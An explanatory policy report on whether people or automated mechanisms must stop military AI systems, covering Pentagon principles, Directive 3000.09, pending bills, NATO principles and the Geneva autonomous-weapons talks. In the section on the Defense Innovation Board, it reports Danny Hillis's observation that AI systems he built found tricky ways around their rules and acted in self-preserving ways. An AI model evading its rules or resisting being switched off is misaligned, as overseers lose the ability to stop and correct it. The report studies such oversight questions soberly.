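# Human versus automated disengagement of military AI systems

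## What does it mean to disengage or deactivate a military AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer drones, aim and fire defensive guns, identify possible targets in sensor data and guard computer networks. These systems sometimes behave in ways their users did not intend. This can happen when a camera system misidentifies a tractor as a tank, an enemy feeds false signals to a radar, or a programming error surfaces in untested conditions. The United States and many of its allies therefore want a way to stop a system when it behaves in unintended ways. Most of their policies do not specify whether a person must order the stop, or whether the system itself or a separate monitoring device may stop it without a human command.

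Much of the vocabulary comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by an operator. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, due by early September, as NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the January 2023 text appears to be the latest the department has published.

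### Ending an action and switching off a system

Disengaging a military AI system means ending or suspending its current action, such as an attack, though the system may stay switched on. Deactivating it means switching off the system, or one of its functions, so that it cannot act until it is restarted. A gun that breaks off its attack on one aircraft but keeps searching the sky has disengaged. If the crew cuts power to the firing circuit, they have deactivated the gun's ability to fire, though its radar may still be running. "Stop" can refer to either disengagement or deactivation.

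The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "unintended engagement" but not disengaging or deactivating. Two other American texts refer to termination instead. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) described the directive as ensuring that weapons "allow for termination". A draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would require methods for "intervention or termination", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Termination could mean calling off one attack or shutting down the whole weapon, and each would need different controls.

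Some related acts are easy to confuse with a stop. A system refuses a target when the software, or the person supervising it, passes over a possible target before any attack begins. Nothing has gone wrong, and the search continues. Permanent withdrawal from service is a decision by a commander or a ministry to stop using a weapon, whereas a crew may reactivate a deactivated weapon within seconds. A stop can end in self-destruction, which is irreversible.

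Switching off a launcher does not stop a missile it has already fired, so aborting a munition in flight is a separate action. American forces have used different code words for the two. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multiservice Brevity Codes* (2002) defines "cease engagement" as an order to halt the firing sequence against one target, while letting guided missiles already in the air continue to intercept it. "Cease fire" also lets weapons in flight complete their intercept. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that includes destroying any missiles in flight. The wording may have changed in later editions, the newest of which is the Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025).

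### Three triggers, two weapons

Two hypothetical weapons illustrate the choices. One is a loitering munition, a drone that a platoon launches from a tube. It circles for up to forty minutes over an area the operator has marked on a map, using a camera to look for armoured vehicles. When it finds one, it dives at it and explodes. A radio link carries video to the operator and commands back to the drone, unless the enemy is jamming the link.

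The other weapon is an automatic gun on a frigate with two hundred people aboard. Its radar tracks anything that flies low and fast towards the ship, and in automatic mode it fires without a further order. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* that the American Phalanx, a real gun of this kind, fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile of the ship.

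Suppose the munition mistakenly starts its dive on a farm tractor, and the gun begins to track a friendly helicopter returning to the ship. An operator, the weapon's own software, or a runtime monitor could stop either weapon. A runtime monitor is a component, separate from the main controller, that watches a system in operation and can restrict or halt it.

| What triggers the stop | Loitering munition diving on a tractor | Ship's gun tracking a friendly helicopter |
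|---|---|---|
| An operator | The operator recognises the tractor on the video and sends a command to break off. | A sailor at the console orders the gun to hold fire, or switches it to manual. |
| The system itself | The targeting software's confidence that this is an armoured vehicle falls below a set level, and the drone climbs away. | The gun's software picks up the helicopter's identification signal and breaks off. |
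| A runtime monitor | A second computer on board detects that the dive will end outside the marked area, and overrides the controller. | A separate safety computer finds the barrel pointing into the helicopters' approach lane, and cuts the firing circuit. |

The operator's command is a human stop, meaning that it takes effect only when a person orders it at the time. The other two rows describe automatic stops, which take effect without such an order. People also set the conditions for these stops, by drawing the munition's search area and choosing the confidence level, but they did so hours or years earlier, without knowing about this tractor.

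Some arrangements are borderline because they combine human and automated steps. If the gun's safety computer only sounds an alarm and a sailor then orders the hold, the stop is human, even though a machine detected the fault. If a munition breaks off by itself and prompts the operator to decide whether to continue, the disengagement is automatic and the decision that follows is human. The directive allows for this second arrangement by requiring a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended to either terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing.

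The idea that either a person or a machine might impose a stop predates the current debate about AI. *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, an American military standard for display symbols, has markers for air-defence tracks under a "hold fire" or "cease fire" status, which may come from "either automatic or operator action". Another marker shows that an automatic engagement is on hold. An operator would see on the screen that firing had stopped, but the markers' definitions do not distinguish a stop that a colleague ordered from one that the equipment imposed.

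### How closely people supervise

The available triggers for disengagement depend on how closely people are monitoring the system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is.

With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive calls such weapons semi-autonomous. Our munition would work this way if it sent back a picture of each vehicle and waited for approval before diving. The operator could then prevent an attack by doing nothing, but might be unable to stop one after approving it. Semi-autonomous weapons also include "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on the chosen target without further guidance from the operator.

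With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets without waiting for approval, while an operator watches and can intervene. The ship's gun in automatic mode fits this description if a sailor sits at the console with a working hold-fire control. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that the operator be able to end an engagement, even after a weapon failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition does not establish whether people can react fast enough to do this when a missile is approaching.

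A human "out of the loop" has no further role once the weapon is active. Unless someone regains contact, only an automatic mechanism can stop it. The Congressional Research Service contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, while the directive counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. In the NOTUS report, a Pentagon official says that a human is always in the loop. The official may be describing current practice or using the phrase loosely, but keeping a human in the loop is not a legal requirement. The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets unaided.

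A weapon can also move between these levels during a mission. A munition may begin with an operator watching its video, then lose that supervision when it flies into jamming. It then follows its lost-link behaviour, the response its makers or users have programmed for losing contact with the operator. It might return, keep circling, or continue the attack. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could continue to pursue a target that the operator had already selected after the data link failed. In that case, the operator could no longer stop the attack.

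### What happens after the stop

Engineers call the condition a weapon enters when it is stopped a safe state. For the ship's gun this can be simple: the barrels stop turning and the gun stops firing. The munition has no equivalent. If its controller shuts down in the air, a live warhead falls on whatever is below. It first has to disengage by pulling out of the dive, and then it could, for example, resume circling, land in an empty spot, or destroy itself. Circling only postpones the choice, because the battery will run out. Destroying the munition over a field may be harmless, but over a town the fragments could hurt people. The word "safe" describes what the designer intended, but whether the programmed response is actually safe depends on where it happens.

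Someone must also hold restart authority, the power to put a stopped system back into operation. If the gun's safety computer cuts the firing circuit, the authority to restore it might belong to the sailor at the console, to a technician who has checked the radar, or only to the captain. The computer might also restore the circuit itself once the barrel has moved, in which case the stop is only a pause. An easy restart reduces the harm from a mistaken stop, but it also lets a tired or frightened crew switch a faulty gun back on. The directive calls for clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate functions, but it does not specify who must approve a restart after a fault.

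### Stops that do harm

The two possible errors are a false stop, which halts a system that was working as intended, and a missed stop, which is a failure to halt one that was not. Working as intended requires more than working as built, because the directive's definition of failure includes human error, jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as coding errors and malfunctions. A munition with no faulty parts may still need stopping if a decoy has misdirected it.

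A false stop of the munition usually wastes one drone and one chance at a target, although the consequences may be worse for soldiers who were counting on the strike. A missed stop can kill the farmer on the tractor. With the gun, a missed stop can kill the helicopter's crew, but a false stop during a missile attack can lead to deaths on the ship.

Keeping a defensive gun out of automatic mode can reduce the risk of firing at the wrong aircraft, but it can also leave a ship exposed to attack. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. They hit 30 seconds apart, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21, according to *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019). The ship's Phalanx gun was still in stand-by when the attack came, and the Stark never fired a weapon, according to the formal investigation, which the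 U.S. Navy released in 2018. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, the Los Angeles Times reported in *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

A ship whose gun has shut itself down by mistake would be in much the same position as the Stark when the missiles arrived. The Stark's case was not a false stop, since nobody had stopped its gun because of a fault, and the gun's mode was only one of several failings. The investigators found that the technician assigned to operate the gun had left the control room on personal business, and that the officer in charge there had given little thought to the possibility that the Iraqi pilot would attack.

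In a more recent case, people with the authority to stop a ship's firing were slow to act on a plain warning that it was hitting its own side. On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F fighter over the Red Sea and nearly hit another, according to the US Navy's summary of its inquiry. A voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025), an account of the inquiry, reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. No one died or suffered major injuries. The Navy blamed the misidentification on poor training together, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the carrier group, and did not describe a system firing outside human control.

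The Department of Defense directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. It explicitly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing, so a weapon that stopped whenever there was any doubt would not meet this standard.

### Software without a trigger of its own

Much military AI has no weapon attached. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and coordinates large numbers of drones. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting, became a formal procurement programme in March 2026. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should extend to any software that can select and engage targets without further human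 intervention, because the decision to strike is increasingly made in that software rather than in the drone.

Stopping such software raises the launcher problem on a larger scale. Switching it off prevents new target assignments, but drones that already have targets may fly on unless the stop command reaches them too. A mistaken stop could also leave many units at once without the picture of the battlefield they relied on.

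Software that defends computer networks is more like the ship's gun. If it wrongly cuts off a hospital ship's communications, someone needs to stop it quickly, but switching it off during an intrusion lets the attacker in. Directive 3000.09's rules on terminating an engagement do not cover this software, because the directive does not apply to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, unarmed vehicles, or systems that are not weapons.

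## What do US texts say about who or what must trigger the stop?

The broadest US rule on stopping military AI is a clause in the AI ethical principles that Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted in February 2020. It applies to both combat and non-combat systems, including the network-defence software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The clause requires an ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways, but does not specify whether a person or a machine must do it. A version from four months earlier included the words "human or automated".

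### An amendment on the day

The principles began with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology experts that advises the defence secretary and was then chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reports that Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, asked the Board for advice in 2018, after some 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, an early Pentagon effort to identify suspected militants with AI. The Board cut 25 draft principles to five and issued them on 31 October 2019 as non-binding advice to the Pentagon. The fifth principle, "governable", dealt with stopping a system.

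Members changed that principle during the meeting. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, printed both versions. Under the draft, the Pentagon's AI systems should be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that showed unintended behaviour, escalatory or otherwise. The final text calls instead for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of such systems. It appears in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a supporting document to the recommendations.

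The subject of the draft's sentence is "AI systems", so read literally, it requires the AI to detect the fault and carry out the shutdown. Breaking Defense read it as a call for military AI to diagnose itself, which the site considered beyond the technology of 2019. Milo Medin, a Board member and Google vice president, told reporters that the original wording also allowed a person to do it. The amendment removed the ambiguity by naming both.

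### Why the Board changed it

Published accounts of the reason differ in emphasis, and Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* emphasizes automated disengagement. It reports that the Board debated in public whether people should be able to turn off an AI weapon after activating it. The discussion seemed to center on whether the weapon would then have to be slow enough for people to intervene, which would often defeat its purpose. The Board agreed that there had to be an off switch, but that it might have to work without human intervention.

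Medin emphasised the word "human", saying that a fellow member, Danny Hillis, "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reports that Hillis was worried because AI systems he had built found "very tricky ways around the rules" he set, and some of their behaviour was "kind of self-preserving". He wanted an off switch that could work either automatically or by hand. Klare reports only that some members thought the draft "left too much to chance", which could support an emphasis on either human or automated disengagement.

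Medin's explanation is the best evidence for why the word "human" was added, because he sat on the Board and was discussing that word on the day of the change. Brookings does not compare the draft with the final text, and describes the debate more than the edit. The two accounts are compatible, since speed was a reason to allow automatic stops and software that works around its rules was a reason not to rely on automatic stops alone.

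The amended wording still does not require both human and automated disengagement, so a weapon with only one would comply. Michael McQuade, another Board member, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the wording was neutral on whether a person, a conventional automated system or an AI should control the off switch. Medin thought the automated kind should use ordinary software with predictable if-then rules to monitor the less predictable AI, or hardware that makes certain actions physically impossible. The software option is a runtime monitor, which does not require the AI to recognise its own mistakes.

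### When to ask and when to halt

In the supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board wrote that people cannot be in the loop all the time because of "the scale of interactions, time, and cost". It wanted AI systems to detect when they had moved outside the conditions they were designed for. Some should then "reach back" to a human operator for guidance, and others should halt their own actions. The Board left the choice to each system's designers. In a footnote, the Board added that this self-monitoring matters most where the risks are high and the technology is immature.

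Both responses require the machine to detect a problem first. A loitering munition, for example, must detect that the landscape below is unlike anything in its training data before it can request instructions from the platoon. If it fails to do so, neither response helps, and the operator has to spot the error on the video.

The Board's concern with "escalatory" behaviour came from a different danger, that two countries' AI systems might react to each other so quickly that leaders would have no time to calm a crisis. The Board compares the remedy to the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a preset threshold. It suggests limiting the types or amounts of force a system may use, separating AI cyber systems from one another, and requiring layers of authorisation. These measures mostly restrict what a system can do in the first place, rather than stop it automatically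 as a circuit breaker would.

In footnote 85 of the document, the Board considered whether the Pentagon should build only AI systems that it can disable completely. It observed that the department already has weapons without AI that it "cannot turn off or call back after a certain point", and that a higher bar for AI could constrain the department. The footnote gives no examples, but an artillery shell would be one. The Board also called concerns about AI systems learning to disobey commands "not unreasonable", and said it worded the principle to balance these considerations. It apparently did not mean to rule out a munition that nobody can stop in the last seconds of its dive, although the principle contains no such exception.

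The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes arms control agreements, had asked for a firmer rule than the Board's principle, which allows an automatic stop on lost contact but does not require one. According to Klare, writing in the association's own magazine, its statement to the Board called for human control over all weapon systems and for autonomous systems to deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their operators. The second demand complements the first, because operators cannot stop a weapon once they lose contact with it. The request, as Klare reports it, does not specify what a drone should do if it is deactivated in the air.

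### The words the Pentagon removed

In a memorandum dated 21 February 2020, Esper accepted the five principles with changes. The new wording is in the U.S. Department of Defense press release that announced them, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The three versions of the clause compare as follows.

| Version | Wording on stopping a system |
|---|---|
| Board's draft, October 2019 | "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
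| Board's final text, 31 October 2019 | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation of deployed systems" with the same kinds of behaviour |
| Pentagon principles, February 2020 | "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" |

The Pentagon removed "human or automated" and "escalatory or other", which brought the clause close to the Board's draft. No reason for the deletion is on public record. The release credits the Board's recommendations but does not mention that the department altered them. Officials may have considered "human or automated" redundant, since it covers every possible trigger, or they may have wanted to avoid a public commitment on the subject. No evidence favours either guess.

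The deletion made little difference to what a designer has to build. Under both the Board's text and the Pentagon's, either an automatic stop or a human stop is enough alone. The department removed the explicit assurance that an automatic stop was enough, along with the clause's only mention of a person. Removing "escalatory" probably mattered less, because unintended escalation is still unintended behaviour.

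The new sentence is also grammatically ambiguous about who or what must be able to stop a system. Under it, "The Department" is to design AI capabilities "while possessing the ability" to disengage or deactivate deployed systems. If "possessing" refers to the department, a commander with a working switch is enough, but if it refers to the AI capabilities, each system needs some means of stopping itself.

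### Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons repeats the 2020 clause and requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with it. The directive's own provisions are more specific and make the trigger depend on what has gone wrong.

The U.S. Department of Defense comes closest to requiring an automatic stop. Under its rule, a weapon that cannot stay within its commander's limits must end the engagement or obtain operator input before continuing. In either case the weapon has to detect the problem, and if it asks for input, it must suspend the attack until the operator answers. The natural reading is that the weapon must disengage automatically, at least temporarily, and that the designer may choose whether an operator can then let it continue.

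This provision covers only some faults. Suppose the munition's search area ends at a road. If its dive would take it across the road, it has to break off or request operator input. If the tractor is on the near side and the camera has mistaken it for a tank, the munition is still within its time and area limits. The provision would then stop it only if the commander's constraints also included something like a minimum confidence in the identification.

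Officials who review a new autonomous weapon must verify, before formal development, that its design includes this behaviour. The list of checks before fielding does not repeat this requirement, but it does require evidence from realistic tests and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming prevents later errors but is too slow to stop an attack in progress.

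The directive's main provision for human stops calls for "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". It applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and reviewers check that autonomous weapons meet it before they are fielded. The provision sets no time limit for shutting down a function and does not require that operators be able to contact a weapon in flight. A munition that operators can disarm on the ground but cannot contact in the air might comply.

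The directive sets a stronger requirement for operator-supervised weapons, whose operators must by definition be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Most autonomous weapons need the consent of two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development, and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons can skip this review if they attack only objects, not people, and defend a base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed uncrewed one. The frigate's gun would qualify for this exemption if its crew could call off its fire. A similar gun without that control could still enter service, but only after the senior review, so the directive does not require a timely human stop for every autonomous weapon.

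The directive requires every weapon it covers to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force, but this does not settle who or what must trigger the stop. The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase refers to human involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not to manual control of it. A commander can exercise that judgment before launch and have no means of stopping the weapon afterwards.

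No provision deals specifically with lost contact. The directive mentions "communications degradation" and jamming only in its glossary, as possible causes of failure. Designers have a general duty to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures, which they could meet by having the munition return home, circle or break off. They could also have it continue the attack, as long as it stayed within its commander's limits and the reviewers accepted the risk. The rules still do not include the automatic deactivation that the Arms Control Association sought in 2019.

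There is some doubt about how firmly the directive binds the department. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text's requirement for human judgement replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will", which only suggests that something is certain to happen. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was unintentional and followed the department's style guide. The clause on terminating an engagement also uses "will". The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, including its check on that clause, in cases of urgent military need, but this power does not cover the underlying policy. The Congressional Research Service reports that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any such waiver.

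### The revision ordered in 2026

The revision that President Trump ordered in June 2026 may change these rules. The order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year afterward. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The summary does not mention who or what should trigger a stop, but it does mention that contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval.

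Staff were hurrying in mid-June to meet the order's 90-day deadline, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The lawmaker, Gallego, asked the defence secretary what would offset the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force. An update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan urged the Pentagon to clarify its definitions.

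The department could have met the deadline without releasing the new text. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. If the revision removes or rewrites the clause on terminating an engagement, Congress should at least receive the kind of explanation that is missing for the 2020 deletion.

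### What Congress might require

Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI in June 2026. Of these, the annual defence authorization bill has the best prospects, because Congress passes a version every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. Its language on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association.

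According to the association, weapons would have to allow human operators to supervise them, include methods for intervention or termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Operators would also receive adequate monitoring data. Together, these provisions effectively require that a person be able to stop the weapon, since supervision and intervention both need a person who can act. They go further than the directive, which guarantees this ability only for operator-supervised weapons.

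The position on automatic stops is less clear. A fail-safe usually activates by itself when something breaks. Here its purpose is to hand control to a person rather than halt the weapon. This could work well for the frigate's gun, because a sailor is sitting at the console. Manual control is of no use for a munition in heavy jamming unless somebody can contact it, and the association's description does not specify what the weapon should do until then.

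The committee's draft would also turn the directive's review process into law and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could eventually show how often people and machines stop weapons wrongly or fail to stop them. The bill was unfinished on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong protections.

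The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, is more detailed. It would apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or attack targets. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The committee based its own draft mainly on the Coons-Reed text, and the HALO Act appears to have gone no further.

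Much of the bill adapts the directive, replacing "will" with "shall" and tightening the provisions on stopping. A weapon unable to keep an engagement within its limits would have to terminate it "until additional human operator and commander evaluation is completed". The bill drops the directive's alternative of requesting operator input while the attack is on hold. People would have to assess what went wrong and recommend changes before preparations for an attack could restart. More clearly than any other US text in this group, the bill would make the stop automatic and leave the decision to restart to humans.

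The bill also widens the provision for human stops. Trained operators would need clear procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions", whereas the directive refers only to activating and deactivating "system functions". The word "all" would prevent designers from leaving a weapon's guidance or fuse beyond the operator's control. Like the directive, the bill sets no time limit and does not specify whether the procedures must work after launch.

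The HALO Act includes a rule for lost contact, which the directive lacks. If communications with an uncrewed platform fail or degrade, its weapon must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. The loitering munition from the earlier examples, which chooses which vehicles to attack, could not begin an attack while the enemy was jamming its link. The bill would still allow a munition to hit a particular vehicle that its operator had selected before the jamming started, which early versions of the Switchblade 600 could do. This safeguard is narrower than the Arms Control Association's 2019 proposal, under which the weapon would have deactivated.

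The bill would keep a person involved in the decision to stop. It forbids any use of AI that removes a human from the chain of decisions critical to presidential action, including "initiating or terminating nuclear weapons employment". An AI system that called off a nuclear strike without human involvement would break this rule, even though calling off a strike sounds safe. The ban covers only AI, so it might not apply to a simple mechanical cut-out. The Arms Control Association describes the ban in the committee's draft as covering decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and does not mention ending an attack.

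The HALO Act would also give the 2020 principles legal force. It would require AI in weapons to be consistent with them as they stood on 1 January 2025, so a later Pentagon revision could not weaken the standard. Because the law would keep the wording that Esper approved, it would still not specify whether unintended behaviour in general requires a human or an automatic stop.

The table lists the trigger that each text requires. "Not specified" means that the text does not settle the question for that situation.

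| Text | Situation | Required trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's draft, October 2019 | Unintended behaviour | Not specified | Replaced the same day |
| Defense Innovation Board, final text, October 2019 | Unintended behaviour | Either suffices | Advice only |
| Pentagon principles, February 2020 | Unintended behaviour | Not specified | Adopted as department policy |
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Attack exceeds its limits | Automatic stop, which may be a pause for operator input | Latest published version; revision ordered |
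| Directive 3000.09 | Deactivating functions | Human stop, with no time limit | As above |
| Directive 3000.09 | Operator-supervised weapon fails | Human stop, before unacceptable damage | As above |
| Directive 3000.09 | Lost contact | Not specified | As above |
| Senate committee's defence bill, June 2026 | Intervention or termination | Human stop; automatic stop not specified | Draft; unfinished in late October |
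| HALO Act, June 2026 | Attack exceeds its limits | Automatic stop, with human evaluation before restart | Introduced and sent to committee |
| HALO Act | Disabling functions | Human stop, for all functions | As above |
| HALO Act | Lost contact with an uncrewed platform | Automatic block on new targets; no stop required for targets already selected | As above |
| HALO Act | Ending the use of nuclear weapons | Human involvement required wherever AI is used | As above |

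## Do NATO, allied and treaty texts choose between human and automatic stops?

NATO's principles and the main international declaration on military AI both call for a way to stop a system that behaves in unintended ways, but neither specifies whether a person or a machine must trigger the stop. At talks in Geneva, governments considered a clause that would have accepted either. Older treaties, however, require certain mines and torpedoes to become harmless automatically.

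### NATO's principle

NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains six principles of responsible use. They cover every type of AI application that the alliance or its members develop and consider for deployment. NATO treats them as a baseline for members, some of which have their own principles. Under the "governability" principle, which derives from the Pentagon's 2020 wording, AI applications "will allow for" suitable interaction between people and machines, and for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences. They must also allow for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when systems behave in unintended ways.

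The principle does not specify who takes the steps, and its wording permits either a human or an automatic stop. "Allow for" suggests that the application lets somebody else act, which favours a human stop. A sailor who switches the frigate's gun to manual is taking a step that the gun allows for. But the same list includes the ability to detect unintended consequences, which could belong to the software as easily as to the crew, and software that can detect a fault could also respond to it.

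The phrase "appropriate human-machine interaction" does not specify whether stops should be human or automatic. It is listed separately from the steps, and nothing connects the two. A display showing the crew that the gun has shut itself down and a switch that a sailor uses to shut it down are both forms of human-machine interaction. Another of the six principles requires "clear human responsibility", but a commander can be responsible for a weapon that stops itself, for example because the commander approved its settings.

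NATO's wording is looser than the Pentagon's in one respect. The Pentagon requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, whereas NATO gives disengagement and deactivation as examples of steps to take. A NATO member could therefore argue that shrinking a munition's search area or returning a gun to manual aiming is enough.

Two other NATO documents do not mention disengagement or deactivation. The 2024 revision of the strategy only names the six principles. NATO also promises standards, assessment templates and a network of test facilities, any of which could eventually specify what triggers disengagement. In its plan for autonomous systems, NATO applies the principles to systems that use AI and gives its Data and AI Review Board a role in implementing them.

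### The 2023 declaration and the British principles

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at The Hague in February 2023. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that 47 states had endorsed it by November of that year. The declaration is not legally binding. The last of its ten measures asks states to implement safeguards against failures, such as the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems".

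Under this measure, states must put safeguards in place, but they need not give the stop themselves. A trained sailor with a switch and a safety computer that cuts the firing circuit are both safeguards. The wording is also weaker than NATO's, because the ability to respond is only an example of a safeguard, and disengaging is only an example of a response. A state could therefore claim to honour the measure without either.

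The declaration also calls on states to check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning after deployment. This would cover a munition's automatic break-off, and arguably also the controls an operator uses to order one, so the measure protects whichever kind of stop the designer chose.

The British Ministry of Defence adopted AI principles in 2022 and puts them into practice through Joint Service Publication 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI. The principle on responsibility calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. A stop button and a limit that someone sets before launch both qualify, so the principle does not choose between human and automatic stops. At Geneva in September 2026, the British delegate defended this openness, arguing that human mechanisms of control are only one part of the controls a weapon may need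 to comply with the law.

### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as mines and incendiaries, through separate protocols. It has 128 states parties, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). A Group of Governmental Experts met under the treaty for thirty days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group worked by consensus, so a few determined governments could block or weaken any clause. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that changed as the talks went on.

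The GGE on LAWS, in its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, characterised these weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The loitering munition and the frigate's automatic gun would both qualify. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair explained in the final week of talks that the characterisation depends on what a system can do. The gun would therefore presumably count even if the ship's crew always kept it in manual mode.

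The December text listed measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control suited to the context. They include limiting targets, duration and area, and barring the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters. Another measure is to ensure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

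### What "and/or" allows

The three "self-" terms come from the law on landmines. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to the CCW, defines all three as automatic. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the munition, and a self-neutralization mechanism makes it inoperable. Self-deactivation means that an essential part, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly. This is narrower than ordinary deactivation, because nobody can restart the weapon afterwards.

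If the clause is read as "or", a state complies by providing either kind of stop. The frigate's gun would comply with a working hold-fire switch and no automatic cut-out, and a munition that nobody can contact after launch would comply as long as it destroyed itself when its battery ran low. If the clause is read as "and", the weapon needs both. A government could argue that riskier weapons need both because the measures are meant to suit the context, but the clause contains no test for deciding which weapons those are. In practice, the state that builds or uses the weapon would choose.

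The words "can be deactivated" also do not specify who or what deactivates the weapon. The contrast with the "self-" mechanisms implies something outside the weapon, most naturally a person, although a separate monitor would also fit. A weapon with self-deactivating software arguably "can be deactivated" too, but that reading would make the second half of the clause almost redundant, which counts against it.

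The requirement to be timely applies only to the first half of the clause. If the munition destroys itself at the end of its forty minutes in the air, it satisfies the second half, even if nobody could have stopped it from diving on the tractor in the twelfth minute. The clause also omits unintended behaviour, which is the condition for a stop in the NATO principle. A self-destruct timer is an automatic stop, but it triggers after a set time whether or not there is a fault.

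During the debate, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gave a reason for including automatic stops among the ways to ensure human control. In its view, the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. On this view, an automatic stop is a human decision made in advance. For example, someone who sets a timer before launch limits where and when the weapon can do harm.

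### How the wording changed in 2026

The explicit reference to automatic mechanisms appears to have gone by the summer. The chair's draft final report, circulated on 7 July, sets out the measures in paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September, summarises the last measure as the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon. Delegates that day described it in similar terms, and their descriptions still included "in a timely manner".

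The change resembles the Pentagon's 2020 deletion of "human or automated". The makers of a self-neutralizing munition could still claim that it satisfies the new wording, since it "can be neutralized", but they could no longer cite words written specifically for such munitions.

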